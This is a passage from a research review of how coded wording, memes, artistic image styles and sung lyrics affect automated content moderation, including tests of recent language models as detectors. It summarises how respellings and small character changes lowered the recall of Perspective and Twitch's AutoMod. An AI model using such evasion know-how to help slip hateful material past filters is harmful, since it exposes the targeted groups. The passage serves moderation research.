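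Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3, a language model from before ChatGPT, could explain what the dog whistles meant. It gave the hidden meaning in only 8.5% of its answers when the prompt offered no help. This rose to 54% when the prompt included a definition of "dog whistle" and a statement that the term had a secret meaning. It did about twice as well on terms from formal politics as on online slang (56% against 29%). These figures are dated, but the effect of the hint matters for reading newer experiments, because a moderation system gets no hint that an ordinary-looking word may have a second meaning.

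### Humour and irony

Röttger and colleagues considered testing humour in HateCheck but decided against it, because each test statement needed one clear answer. The 21 people they had interviewed, who worked on online hate at 16 organisations, did not broadly agree on when a joke counts as hateful, and one called it a value judgement.

Disagreement over which jokes are hateful makes it hard to measure how many a classifier misses. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 100 jokes about a minority group. If annotators agree that 60 are hateful, including all 50 that were flagged, the classifier missed 10 of 60, or 17%. A researcher who assumed that all 100 were hateful would report that it missed 50%. To show that humour lowered the classifier's score, the researcher would also need to compare each joke with a plain statement of its point, using only pairs in which annotators judged both versions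 hateful. Leaving out the disputed jokes makes the result clearer, but it may also leave out the jokes on which moderators most need guidance.

The nearest thing to a joking tone in these test sets is a cheerful emoji at the end of a hateful sentence. Perspective caught 93% of such sentences in Kirk and colleagues' test, the same share as without the emoji. But it also wrongly flagged 56% of sentences that complimented the same groups and ended with a cheerful emoji, so the emoji seems to have had little effect on its decisions. One of the retrained classifiers, which had learned that emoji carry meaning, caught 100% of the hateful sentences without the emoji but 90% with it, so learning to read tone can apparently make a classifier easier to mislead with it.

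Adding a smiling emoji to a blunt insult is very different from irony, where the words may express the opposite of what the writer thinks. Neither HateCheck nor Hatemoji measures how often a classifier misses an ironic attack compared with the same attack stated plainly. High scores on their explicit hatred are therefore no reason to assume that a classifier will catch hateful jokes.

### Coded posts and current models

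The 2026 experiments use posts that people actually wrote, which include some of this indirectness. Firoozfar and colleagues collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts from October 2025 to May 2026. Two annotators read every post and marked any coded wording. The researchers' models identified coded posts with 83% to 84% accuracy. They compared several prompts, and the best one described 11 ways of hiding meaning, such as respelling a word, using one that sounds similar, or giving an existing word a new sense.

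The description raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by about six points from 79%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about one point from 82% and DeepSeek V4's by about three points from 80%. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with two older classification schemes than with no scheme, so a longer prompt does not always help. The models still fell short of the human annotators, whose agreement score implies that they independently gave the same answer on roughly 93% of posts.

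GPT-5.4's results also differ by the way in which the writer hid the meaning:

| How the writer hid the meaning | Posts | Found without the description | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling | 151 | 80% | 94% |
| Words that sound similar | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| An existing word in a new sense | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| Hints and roundabout phrases | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Metaphor and related figures | 45 | 73% | 93% |
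| Emoji and other symbols | 72 | 83% | 93% |

Respellings and emoji look unusual, and the model found most of them. It did worst on existing words used in new senses, which look normal. Metaphor doesn't fit this pattern well, but only 45 posts used it. Firoozfar and colleagues defined these categories themselves, so the second column of percentages probably overstates how well their prompt works. This is less of a problem for the first column.

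With the description, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the individual coded expressions, up from 48%, but the share of its findings that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues warn against removing posts on the basis of such findings. The experiment can't show that coded wording caused a moderation system to miss a violation, because the task was only to spot coded wording and there were no plainly worded versions of the posts to compare them with.

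Wan, Li and Huang (2026) come closer to that comparison in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, which studies Chinese-language reviews of American businesses on Google Maps. The title translates a pun, as the Chinese for "not tasty" sounds like the words for "newspaper eat" when spoken quickly. Of the 7,744 reviews, 900 contain coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of five models at detecting it, found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were coded. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% but had more false alarms. Newer models have since replaced most of these models.

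Wan and colleagues then asked each model to guess how many stars the reviewer had given. They repeated the test after replacing each code with its intended meaning, which changes the review's form but not its content. The figures below are mean squared errors, so lower is better, and a two-star error counts four times as much as a one-star error.

| Model | Reviews without codes | Coded reviews | The same reviews, decoded |
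|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.89 |

All five models did worse on coded reviews than on reviews without codes, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the codes disrupted the models' judgement. The last column only partly supports this. Decoding helped GPT-5-mini and the two small models, Qwen and Llama, but it made almost no difference to Gemini, and DeepSeek did slightly worse. For Gemini and DeepSeek, most of the gap must come from something else about the coded reviews, such as a mixture of praise and complaint that is hard to turn into a star rating.

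The language of the text matters too. Firoozfar and colleagues ran their own test on 800 of these Chinese reviews, about half of them coded. Without the description of coding methods, GPT-5.4 was 58% accurate and DeepSeek V4 was 55%, not much better than guessing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72%. Adding the description raised their accuracy to 70%, 63% and 81% respectively, although it was developed for English.

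### How long a result lasts

In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues showed that misspellings and stray punctuation could sharply lower the toxicity scores given by Google's Perspective. Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted nine of the altered sentences the following year. The sentences had averaged 0.14 in the original experiment but now averaged 0.72, compared with 0.94 for the unaltered versions. Google had evidently updated the system, so the 2017 figures were already badly out of date.

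Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, report that Perspective now gives the altered text from the 2017 attack a high toxicity score. The paper appeared in May 2025, but the check is probably much older, since the introduction describes a crime from 2018 as having happened "last year". The paper gives no date or scores for the check. It also presents new spelling attacks, the best of which evaded detection for 87% of hateful texts, so fixing the published examples had not fixed the general weakness. One of the paper's measures also counts a text as a success when Perspective returned no score, which is a different failure from judging it harmless.

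Some attacks stop working sooner than others. When Rusert and colleagues repeated the strongest attack from 2018 four years later, it had no effect on one classifier that split run-together words before classifying the text. But it still lowered the share of offensive tweets that Perspective caught from 68% to 30%. Evasion can also become easier over time, because a classifier that nobody updates falls behind as slang changes. Perspective is being phased out, so its percentages are now mainly useful for showing which kinds of changes to a text once affected detection and why.

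### Cause and frequency

A paired experiment can establish that a change of wording lowered a particular classifier's score. It can't establish how many violations escape on a platform, because that also depends on how many people restyle their posts. Let $r$ be the share of rule-breaking posts that people restyle, and $\Delta$ the drop in recall on those posts. Restyling then lowers the classifier's overall recall by

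$$r \times \Delta.$$

Rusert and colleagues measured a 43-point drop in recall for Perspective. With a drop of that size, overall recall would fall by less than half a point if people restyled 1% of offensive posts, and by more than 21 points if they restyled half of them. The experiment estimates $\Delta$, but the researchers chose $r$ themselves by rewriting every offensive tweet.

Even $\Delta$ may be different outside the laboratory. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) found that training classifiers on small automatic word swaps did not make them more robust against human-written attacks. They point out that people make larger edits than programs do and learn from each other's successes. A program's average success rate could therefore understate the harm from one good disguise that thousands of people copy, though it could also overstate the danger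 from a user who tries once and gives up.

Counts of coded posts depend heavily on how researchers found the posts. About 45% of Firoozfar and colleagues' posts contained coded language, but they had filled part of the sample by searching for likely terms. Wan and colleagues read all 5,391 Chinese-language reviews in one restaurant collection and found coded language in 19, or 0.35%. That is a real frequency, but only for restaurant reviews up to 2022, and it doesn't measure evasion. The most common code in their full collection appeared 102 times, mostly to sound cute.

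Such a low frequency would make automatic detection difficult even for a good model. In the full collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about 6% of the reviews without codes. At that rate, it would flag about 340 of the 5,391 restaurant reviews, and only about one in 20 of those would contain a code. It would probably do somewhat better in practice, because many of the uncoded reviews in the full collection were included only because a search had mistaken them for coded ones.

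## Experiments on images, video and sound: memes, cartoons and songs

A meme is harder to moderate than a written post because a caption and picture that are harmless separately can be hateful together, so a platform that scores them separately may pass both. Software usually has to transcribe a song before a text classifier can judge it, and mistakes in the transcript can change the result. Most experiments on these media measure how well software handles them. Very few test whether a classifier that catches a message in plain form still catches it as a drawing or a song.

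### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook wanted a test that no classifier could pass by looking at only the caption or only the picture. Their paper, *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), gives the example of a compliment about how someone smells, which is kind over a picture of roses but unkind over one of a skunk.

The researchers started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and narrowed these to about 46,000 candidate memes. They left out memes with slurs because the words alone would show that they were hateful. Annotators rebuilt the memes with licensed stock photographs that kept the original meaning, and a different group rated how hateful the new versions were. For each hateful meme, annotators then tried to make harmless counterparts by changing the picture or the caption just enough to remove the hate.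 The finished collection has 10,000 memes.

Half of the memes in the test set are hateful, most of them only because of how the picture and caption combine. A classifier given only captions must assign the same label to a hateful meme and a harmless counterpart with the same caption, so it gets one of them wrong. Such counterparts make up 20% of the test set. If each is paired with a different hateful meme in the set, a caption-only classifier can't exceed 80% accuracy. The same limit applies to a picture-only classifier.

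In practice, the classifiers limited to either the caption or the picture did far worse than that. The caption-only one was 63% accurate and the better of two picture-only ones was 53% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. The best model that used both reached 69%, while trained annotators agreed with the official label on 85% of the memes.

The counterparts make this a good test of whether a model combines caption and picture, but they change the message, whereas a style shift keeps it. The test also has no plain-sentence versions of the insults, so it can't show whether a model that misses a hateful meme would have missed the same insult in plain text.

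Facebook then ran a competition with 3,173 participants, according to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the third-placed entry. The competition used a new test set of 2,000 memes. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that this set included harmless counterparts chosen because an existing model had misclassified them. Scores on the two test sets are therefore not directly comparable.

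### Models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models are almost as accurate as people when trained on this particular collection. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 82% accuracy with a fairly small model. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% with a similar model, up from 63.4% before training.

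Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the model struggled partly because it lacked the background knowledge needed to understand the memes. Training on the correct labels alone raised its accuracy to 75.6%. Accuracy reached 81.9% when they first trained it on background from Wikipedia about the people, events and symbols in the training memes. A final round of training on the memes it classified with the least confidence produced the rest of the improvement. However, the program that wrote the background notes had access to the correct labels, so the notes may also have taught the model what counts as hateful in this collection.

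General-purpose models do less well without such training, and their scores vary with the set-up. Mei and colleagues measured 65% for GPT-4o. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports 74% for GPT-5-mini. *PEST* (2026) reports about 80 out of 100 for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few labelled examples. That figure is a macro-F1 score, though, which combines precision and recall for each class, hateful and harmless, and then averages the two results.

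| System | Trained on these memes? | Accuracy on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2020 (Kiela and colleagues) | Yes | 69% |
| GPT-4o (Mei and colleagues) | No | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini (Bhaskar and colleagues) | No | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained (Xu and colleagues) | No | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | 84% |
| Annotators in 2020 (Kiela and colleagues) | Trained in the definition | 85% |

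The training doesn't carry over well to other memes. One model that Mei and colleagues tested was 79% accurate on memes about COVID-19 after training on that subject, but only 49% accurate after training on Hateful Memes. Their method largely avoided this drop by looking up similar memes whose labels it already had. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained four classifiers on memes about LGBTQ+ people, and these scored only 55% to 61% on Hateful Memes.

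Sharma and Patil also report that trained meme classifiers still outperformed the leading general models of 2026 on the COVID-19 memes. Their own classifier, trained on that collection, was 88% accurate. Even BERT, an old text model that was given only the captions, reached 76% after training. Of two general models that were also given the pictures, Qwen2.5-VL did better than BERT (83%) and LLaVA-1.5-7B did worse (73%). BERT probably beat LLaVA because it had learned how this collection's annotators used the label "harmful", not because it understood the memes better. Low scores for general models on such tests are therefore weak evidence that the models missed the memes' meaning.

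### Unfamiliar kinds of meme

Bhaskar and colleagues built a harder test of 5,000 memes by adapting 500 basic memes to each of ten target groups. The memes take 25 forms, including sarcasm, visual metaphor and harmless memes that object to hate. A model trained on the Hateful Memes dataset had a macro-F1 score of 74 on that dataset but only 46 on the new test. GPT-5-mini, with no special training, fell from 74 to 50. The researchers conclude that models rely on superficial cues from familiar datasets.

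It would be easy to read these low scores as hateful memes slipping through, but false alarms were at least as large a problem. The test portion has 3,000 hateful memes and 1,500 harmless ones. GPT-5-mini was right about 58.4% of them, or roughly 2,627, and wrong about 1,873. If $a$ is the number of hateful memes it caught and $b$ the number of harmless ones it passed, its macro-F1 of 0.502 requires

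$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a + 1873} + \frac{2b}{2b + 1873}\right) = 0.502, \qquad a + b = 2627.$$

The only solution that fits the class sizes is about $a = 2224$ and $b = 403$, so GPT-5-mini flagged about 74% of the hateful memes and 73% of the harmless ones. It could hardly tell the two kinds apart.

Unfamiliarity may explain much of this, as it did with hateful emoji. A small adjustment learned from 500 of the new memes raised one untrained model's score from 46 to 73. But the same four researchers designed the memes for both the adjustment and the test, so the adjusted model might still fail on memes made by other people. The collection also can't show which form hides a message best, because memes in different forms carry different messages.

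*AHA-Memes* (2026), which tests models on Arabic memes, provides clearer evidence of missed hate. Models without special training missed many of the hateful memes, and the best of the trained models caught roughly two-thirds. The researchers inspected Gemini 2.5 Pro's misses and found that misreading the caption or the picture was not the cause. Its false alarms were offensive jokes in dialect that the annotators had judged not to be hateful. Both kinds of mistake concern whether a joke amounts to hate, which people also found hard to decide for written humour.

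A correct classification does not prove that a model understood the meme. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the explanations given by four older models and found that some correct classifications came with faulty reasoning. The models also sometimes overreacted to keywords or missed coded hate.

### Photographs, paintings and AI-generated pictures

Style is easier to isolate in a picture without a caption, because software can change a photograph's style without changing the scene. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) did this on a small scale as part of a larger comparison. That comparison tested eight classifiers, now dated, on about 10,000 images, half from the web and half from AI image generators. The scores below are for sexual images and combine precision and recall.

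| Classifier | Training images | Real-world images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real-world | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | Real-world | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The two classifiers trained only on real-world images did worse on AI-generated ones, while the one trained on AI-generated images did better on them. This is consistent with distribution shift. But the two image sets differ in scenes as well as style, and the scores combine missed images with false alarms, so we can't tell from them how much recall changed.

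Qu and colleagues looked through the mistakes and noticed that classifiers often passed AI-generated nudity and violence in an artistic style. To test whether the style was responsible, they took 40 real-world images that the relevant classifiers had correctly flagged. They used an image generator to turn each into an oil painting at six strengths, from barely visible to heavy, and to make three versions with a different layout. They then checked by eye that the content was the same, which left 17 originals and their 153 variations. Three classifiers generally made more mistakes as the painted style grew stronger.

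This is the best direct evidence that a visual style can lower a classifier's recall, since people had confirmed that the scene stayed the same. The test is small, though. One image out of 17 changes a rate by about six percentage points, and by more for a classifier that saw only the sexual or only the violent images. Qu and colleagues also chose originals that the classifiers had got right, so any change to the images, even a meaningless one, could only have lowered the score. The steady decline with stronger styles makes it less likely that this alone explains the drop, but a control with some other edit of similar size would have settled the question.

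The loss of 23 originals suggests that repainting a picture often changes what it shows, and a study that skipped the check would have counted some correct verdicts as mistakes. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether unsafe content remains unsafe once it is art. They decided that it does, but a platform might decide otherwise. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions, has had to consider such questions about cartoons.

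Classifiers also often flag art that they should allow. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three nudity classifiers on collections of art in which every image counted as safe. They wrongly flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of one collection, and between 7.4% and 35.8% of another. An artistic style therefore doesn't reliably hide nudity from these classifiers.

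Evidence about drawn nudity is weaker. *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* (2024) found that a tool for examining seized devices missed some manga images that people easily recognised as nude. It also missed some ordinary photographs for no apparent reason, so the drawing style may not have been the cause. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) tested nudity detection on photographs and sketches, but these were in separate collections that could differ in subject as well as style.

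The largest drop in recall comes from *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The best of six image classifiers caught 70% of hateful words and 85% of hateful symbols in plain view, but only 21% and 25% when they were hidden in innocent-looking scenes. This is closer to hiding a message than to restyling it, since human annotators missed about a third of the hidden messages without help.

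More recent work on image classifiers has turned to how well they adapt to different policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe versions of similar images and judges them under several policies. It found that current models fit the policy they were trained on and adapt badly to a new one. The study varies the content and the policy but not the visual style, so it doesn't test how models handle cartoons or paintings. It still suggests that a model could misjudge a cartoon because the platform's policy differs from the one the model learned.

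### Disturbing cartoons for children

In the late 2010s, parents and journalists drew attention to YouTube videos that showed familiar cartoon characters in violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing scenes. People called this "Elsagate", after a character in Disney's *Frozen*. The videos look like a clear case of harmful material getting past moderation in cartoon form.

The cartoon form probably made the videos harder to find. According to *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019), disturbing videos had thumbnails much like those of suitable ones, showing cartoons and fictional characters. A classifier that learned to associate such characters with children's entertainment would have relied on a misleading cue. *Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* (2019) adds that good detectors of pornography and violence already existed, but these videos were very different from the material those detectors were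 meant for. Both studies developed new classifiers specifically for disturbing cartoons.

*Disturbed YouTube for Kids* also found that YouTube had deleted few of the disturbing videos, but this can't be attributed to a fooled classifier. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) suggests that YouTube relied heavily on users to report such videos and on employees to inspect them, so many may have stayed up because nobody had reported them yet. Some were also mild enough for a platform to allow for adults, and were a problem only because small children were watching.

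These studies were designed to recognise a kind of video, not to measure the effect of animation. That would require using one classifier to score live-action and cartoon versions of the same scene. Elsagate videos are animated, but they also differ from ordinary violent footage in their characters, plots and audience, so the fact that they stayed online can't show how much the animation contributed.

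### Sung words

Speech recognition works less well on singing because melody stretches the words and instruments cover them. Researchers measure the damage with the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of words replaced by wrong ones, $D$ the number left out, $I$ the number invented, and $N$ the number of words in the true lyrics. In *Lyrics Transcription for Humans* (2024), version 2 of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, had an error rate of about 38% on songs.

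If each word independently had a 62% chance of being transcribed correctly, a three-word phrase would come through intact only 24% of the time ($0.62^3$). This estimate is rough because real errors cluster, leaving some lines whole and losing others. Whisper's output also varies between runs, and the researchers averaged five of them. The same unchanged song could therefore pass a text classifier on one upload and fail on the next.

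Which words a model transcribes wrongly matters as much as how many. *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (2026) sorted 200 errors that its best model made after training on Greek songs. In 51 of them, the model replaced a word with one that sounded similar but meant something else, such as "money" for "pity". In another 24, it dropped or invented short grammatical words, and the paper's examples include two Greek words for "not". Losing a "not" can turn a condemnation of violence into a call for it. Errors like these can cause false positives as well as missed violations.

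*Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* (2025) reports that Whisper also sometimes writes text unrelated to the song or keeps repeating a short phrase, and that it tends to leave out backing vocals. In *Jam-ALT* (2023), removing the instruments first mostly made Whisper's transcripts worse, and Whisper often transcribed the isolated vocals in the wrong language. The Greek study, by contrast, recommends isolating the voice, though it found that leftover accompaniment was not the main source of errors.

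These benchmarks compare transcripts with the true lyrics, which is one step short of moderation. Let $q$ be the share of harmful songs whose transcripts keep the offending words, $r$ the share of those transcripts that a text classifier catches, and $r_0$ the share it catches when the words are garbled. Its recall on songs is then

$$q\,r + (1 - q)\,r_0.$$

With invented values of $q = 0.6$, $r = 0.9$ and $r_0 = 0.3$, recall is 66%. If the same words were spoken instead of sung and $q$ rose to 0.95, recall would be 87%. The 21-point difference would come entirely from transcription. Poetic lyrics might also lower $r$, even with a perfect transcript. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving the classifier the printed lyrics as well as the transcript.

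The closest experiments on other material do not settle this question. Qi and colleagues pooled song lyrics with Shakespeare and scripture. Irfan tested tone of voice in conversations, but a singer's cheerful tune may reveal less about intent than a speaker's tone does.

### How much the style explains

The experiments differ most in what they changed between the items they compared.

| Experiment | What changed | What it measured |
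|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes and counterparts (Kiela and colleagues) | Content | Accuracy |
| Memes in 25 forms (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Content and form | Accuracy and macro-F1 |
| Web and AI-generated images (Qu and colleagues) | Content and style | Combined precision and recall |
| Photographs turned into paintings (Qu and colleagues) | Style alone | Share still flagged, from 17 originals |
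| Concealed words and symbols (Qu and colleagues) | Visibility | Recall |
| Children's cartoons (*Disturbed YouTube for Kids*) | Content and style | Features of the videos, and removals |
| Sung lyrics (*Lyrics Transcription for Humans*) | No spoken version | Transcription errors |

The evidence is strongest for still pictures, because the tests on paintings isolate the effect of style, though they cover only a few images and old classifiers. Memes have been tested with far more data and much newer models, but the large tests compare different messages. These tests support the claim that models misjudge memes, but they don't show whether the models would judge a plain caption making the same point any better. The evidence is weakest for songs, where it covers only transcription. Lego-style propaganda videos and AI-made war songs combine animation, captions and singing in a single post. Adding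 up the separate error rates would not predict how a classifier handles them, because the picture might reveal a message that the transcript lost.

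## What creators and users say about coded speech

People who disguise their wording on social media usually have to guess why a post was removed or got disappointingly few views, because they rarely see a classifier's score. Interviews and surveys are good evidence of what they guessed and how they responded, but only a test of the platform can show whether they guessed right.

### Nineteen creators on TikTok

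In the summer of 2022, Klug, Yurechko and their colleague Ella Steen interviewed 19 TikTok creators about algospeak. To find them, the researchers compiled 70 examples from news stories and social media posts, searched TikTok for each one, and messaged 198 people who had used them. Those who agreed to talk were aged 19 to 32, had between 14,000 and 554,100 followers, and made videos about subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ+ life and books.

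Most of the creators had received at least one violation notice, for example for harassment, dangerous acts or nudity. Many had lost videos, and three had lost an account temporarily or permanently. The researchers describe all of the penalised posts as benign, but they seem to base this on what the creators themselves said. Five creators also suspected shadowbanning, in which a platform shows a post to few or no people without telling the person who posted it.

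The creators worked out what triggered the filter mostly by trial and error, though some studied TikTok's rules or copied other creators. Most concluded that TikTok searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords, so they disguised written words more often than spoken ones.

Nine of the creators said the filter ignored context. One of them, who made educational videos about sexual assault, had a video removed for harassment after writing out the word "harassment". Twelve thought removals were random, and sixteen called the filter inaccurate because explicit or hateful videos stayed up while harmless ones came down. Nine thought the system was biased against groups such as Black, disabled or LGBTQ+ people.

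Creators can't easily tell these faults apart. If software matches words but a creator compares removals by meaning, the removals will look random even though the software is consistent. An explicit video may also still be up only because nobody has checked it yet.

Most of the creators believed that algospeak worked, and one put its success rate at 90%. But if a platform removed one in ten of a creator's videos for reasons unrelated to wording, a creator who switched to coded words after a removal would have a 90% chance of seeing the next video stay up, and would naturally credit the coded words. The creator who gave the 90% figure also said that a video about LGBTQ+ issues reached TikTok's main feed only on the eleventh upload, and that it needed a lot of algospeak. People stop re-uploading once a version succeeds, so the wording of the last version will always seem to have worked, even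 if it made no difference.

Three of the 19 suspected that some creators mistook an unpopular video for a suppressed one, and one of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Several others resented having to use it, because dodging the filter took time they would rather have spent on their videos.

### Codes as a shared language

The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun of the University of Illinois studied self-censorship on TikTok with Alexia Fawcett. Calhoun said in an interview (Yates, 2024, *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*) that users from all backgrounds disguised words, but those who most feared suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. TikTok publishes no statistics that would let anyone compare this fear with actual removals.

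Some coded words also stay in use for reasons unrelated to moderation. Calhoun describes one that began when TikTok's text-to-speech voice mispronounced a disguised spelling of "lesbian". Lesbian users liked the mispronunciation and adopted it as a name for themselves. A word like that could outlast any filter that prompted it, so its continued use is weak evidence that the filter still exists.

In *@lgosp3@k*, the linguist erynn young classifies techniques rather than words, including respelling, gesture, metaphor, borrowing from other languages, and adding a false disclaimer to a plainly worded video. young argues that the techniques last longer than any particular code, since users can make a new word when a platform learns the old one. young found no hateful uses while researching the typology, but warns that the same techniques could hide hate speech and that publicity may help platforms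 target algospeak.

### How common it is

The best-known figure comes from TELUS International's *Survey* (2022), which polled 1,000 Americans on 11 August 2022 and found that 30% had used algospeak. Among those aged 18 to 24, 41% had used it, and 51% of all respondents had seen it. If the sample were random, the margin of error on the 30% would be about three percentage points.

The poll's definition is a bigger problem than its sample size. It covered slang, deliberate typos, emojis and words with similar sounds or meanings, so some respondents may have counted ordinary online habits. TELUS International also sells moderation services and used the announcement to urge companies to invest in moderation. The poll is reasonable evidence that many people recognised the practice in 2022, but it did not measure whether the practice worked.

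A later British survey, *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024), asked people who had posted on TikTok about moderation itself. It analysed answers from 627 people, after excluding 200 who failed an attention check. About 13% said TikTok had removed something of theirs, and 14% believed it had suppressed something. The questionnaire gave very low views as an example of a sign of suppression, so the 14% probably includes some people whose videos were unpopular rather than suppressed. Among those who chose "Other" as the type of content suppressed, about a third were unsure why it had happened.

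Disabled respondents reported more removal and suppression than others, even among people who had posted on controversial topics, although the survey can't show whether TikTok treated similar posts differently. Beliefs about censorship did not closely follow personal experience. Nonbinary respondents, for example, were more likely than men to believe that TikTok censored posts about social justice, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported losing such posts. With only 24 nonbinary respondents, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Still, people can learn from other users, as well as from their own removals, what TikTok might censor.

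### What platforms say about particular words

YouTube says it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok also deny penalising particular words, according to the BBC's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). All three companies say they remove or suppress posts only for breaking published rules and always notify the user.

Wording could matter even if these denials are true, because a classifier can learn to associate a word with violations without anyone putting that word on a list. Google's advertising rules for YouTube also limit earnings from a video with moderate profanity in its title or thumbnail, and remove them for stronger profanity. A creator who disguises a swear word may be protecting income from a video that YouTube would have left up anyway.

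Creators also have some reason to distrust the companies. According to the BBC, documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by users who were "ugly", poor or disabled. TikTok said that the policy was a blunt measure against bullying and was no longer in place. Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025. But neither policy is evidence that a code word would have helped, and a moderator who suppresses a video because of how someone looks will do so whatever the caption says.

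### Tests of particular words

In 2022 three German news organisations, NDR, WDR and Tagesschau, found that TikTok was filtering words without telling users. They posted 100 words or combinations of words from different accounts, and 19 failed to appear in at least three attempts, according to Table.Media's *TikTok filters content in Germany* (2022). DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* (2022) reports that the words included "gay" and "queer", and that users could post them but others could not see the posts. TikTok admitted mistakes and confirmed that it used automatic filters, according to Basic Tutorials' *TikTok uses word filters in Germany to suppress certain comments*. It later unblocked some of the words.

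This is strong evidence that the creators' fears were sometimes justified, but it mainly concerns comments, and TikTok may moderate videos differently. The journalists were looking for blocked words, so their results don't show whether disguised versions would have avoided the block.

In an earlier test, three creators tried more than 15,000 words on YouTube in 2019 to see which ones made a video ineligible for advertising (PinkNews, *YouTubers claim site is punishing videos for being 'gay' or 'lesbian'*, 2019). Advertising always came back when they replaced "gay" with "happy", or "lesbian" with "friend", in invented titles that had lost it, according to Tubefilter (2019). YouTube denied the allegations. The results suggest that the words mattered, but the replacements changed what the titles meant, so the test doesn't show that a code viewers understood would have worked. The creators measured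 eligibility for advertising, not reach or removal.

The most thorough test on a live platform examined AutoMod, the tool that the streaming service Twitch uses to screen viewers' chat messages. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent about 300,000 messages through channels that only they could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful ones. The researchers then took 110 slur-free hateful messages that it had missed and replaced the name of the target group with a slur, and AutoMod blocked all of them.

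Twitch's AutoMod also blocked harmless messages that contained sensitive words. The researchers had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements around 20 such words and phrases, and AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Twitch's own rules allow some of these words when the writer clearly means them in an empowering way. The result supports the TikTok creators' complaint about context, though it comes from a different platform.

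Disguising a word could also get it past AutoMod. Minor changes to the form of 50 sensitive phrases cut the share that AutoMod blocked from 100% to as little as 4%, depending on the kind of change. AutoMod still recognised most altered versions of some very common slurs. The changes were mainly typing noise, so the results are weaker evidence about metaphors or new slang. Changing the order of the messages did not change any decision, so the audit found no sign of randomness.

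### Reach is harder to test

Shukla and colleagues could see whether each chat message appeared. A TikTok creator worried about shadowbanning needs to know how many people would have seen the same video with different wording, which outsiders can't observe. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) argues that, without a platform's cooperation, outside audits of visibility can show only correlations. It cites a study of videos about Israel and Gaza in which pro-Palestinian videos had a lower median view count than pro-Israel videos but nearly five times the average, because a few had become hugely popular. A few very popular videos could also skew a comparison of coded and plain videos.

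A code can also increase a video's reach by appealing to viewers. In August 2025, users posted about protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles as if they were describing a music festival. The linguist Adam Aleksic, cited by the BBC, says there was no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. People engaged with the "festival" videos because they enjoyed being in on the joke. The videos did better than plain ones, which convinced users that the censorship was real.

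Ariana Jasmine Afshar, an activist who published a post that used coded speech, told the BBC that she had "no clue" whether the code had helped. The comedian Alex Pearlman had more reason to suspect moderation, because TikTok removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on one day, while Instagram and YouTube left the same videos up. He began using a nickname for Epstein, but found that many viewers didn't know whom he meant. Fillies and colleagues model this trade-off between evading moderation and being understood.

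A better test would randomly assign plain or coded captions to otherwise identical videos on many similar accounts and compare removals and views. None of the tests above did this for TikTok videos.

### When a habit outgrows the rule

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, studied the habit on a much larger scale, in 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels. Of these channels, 73 also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels used captions that replaced Chinese characters with Roman letters, but such captions appeared in only 15% of the videos.

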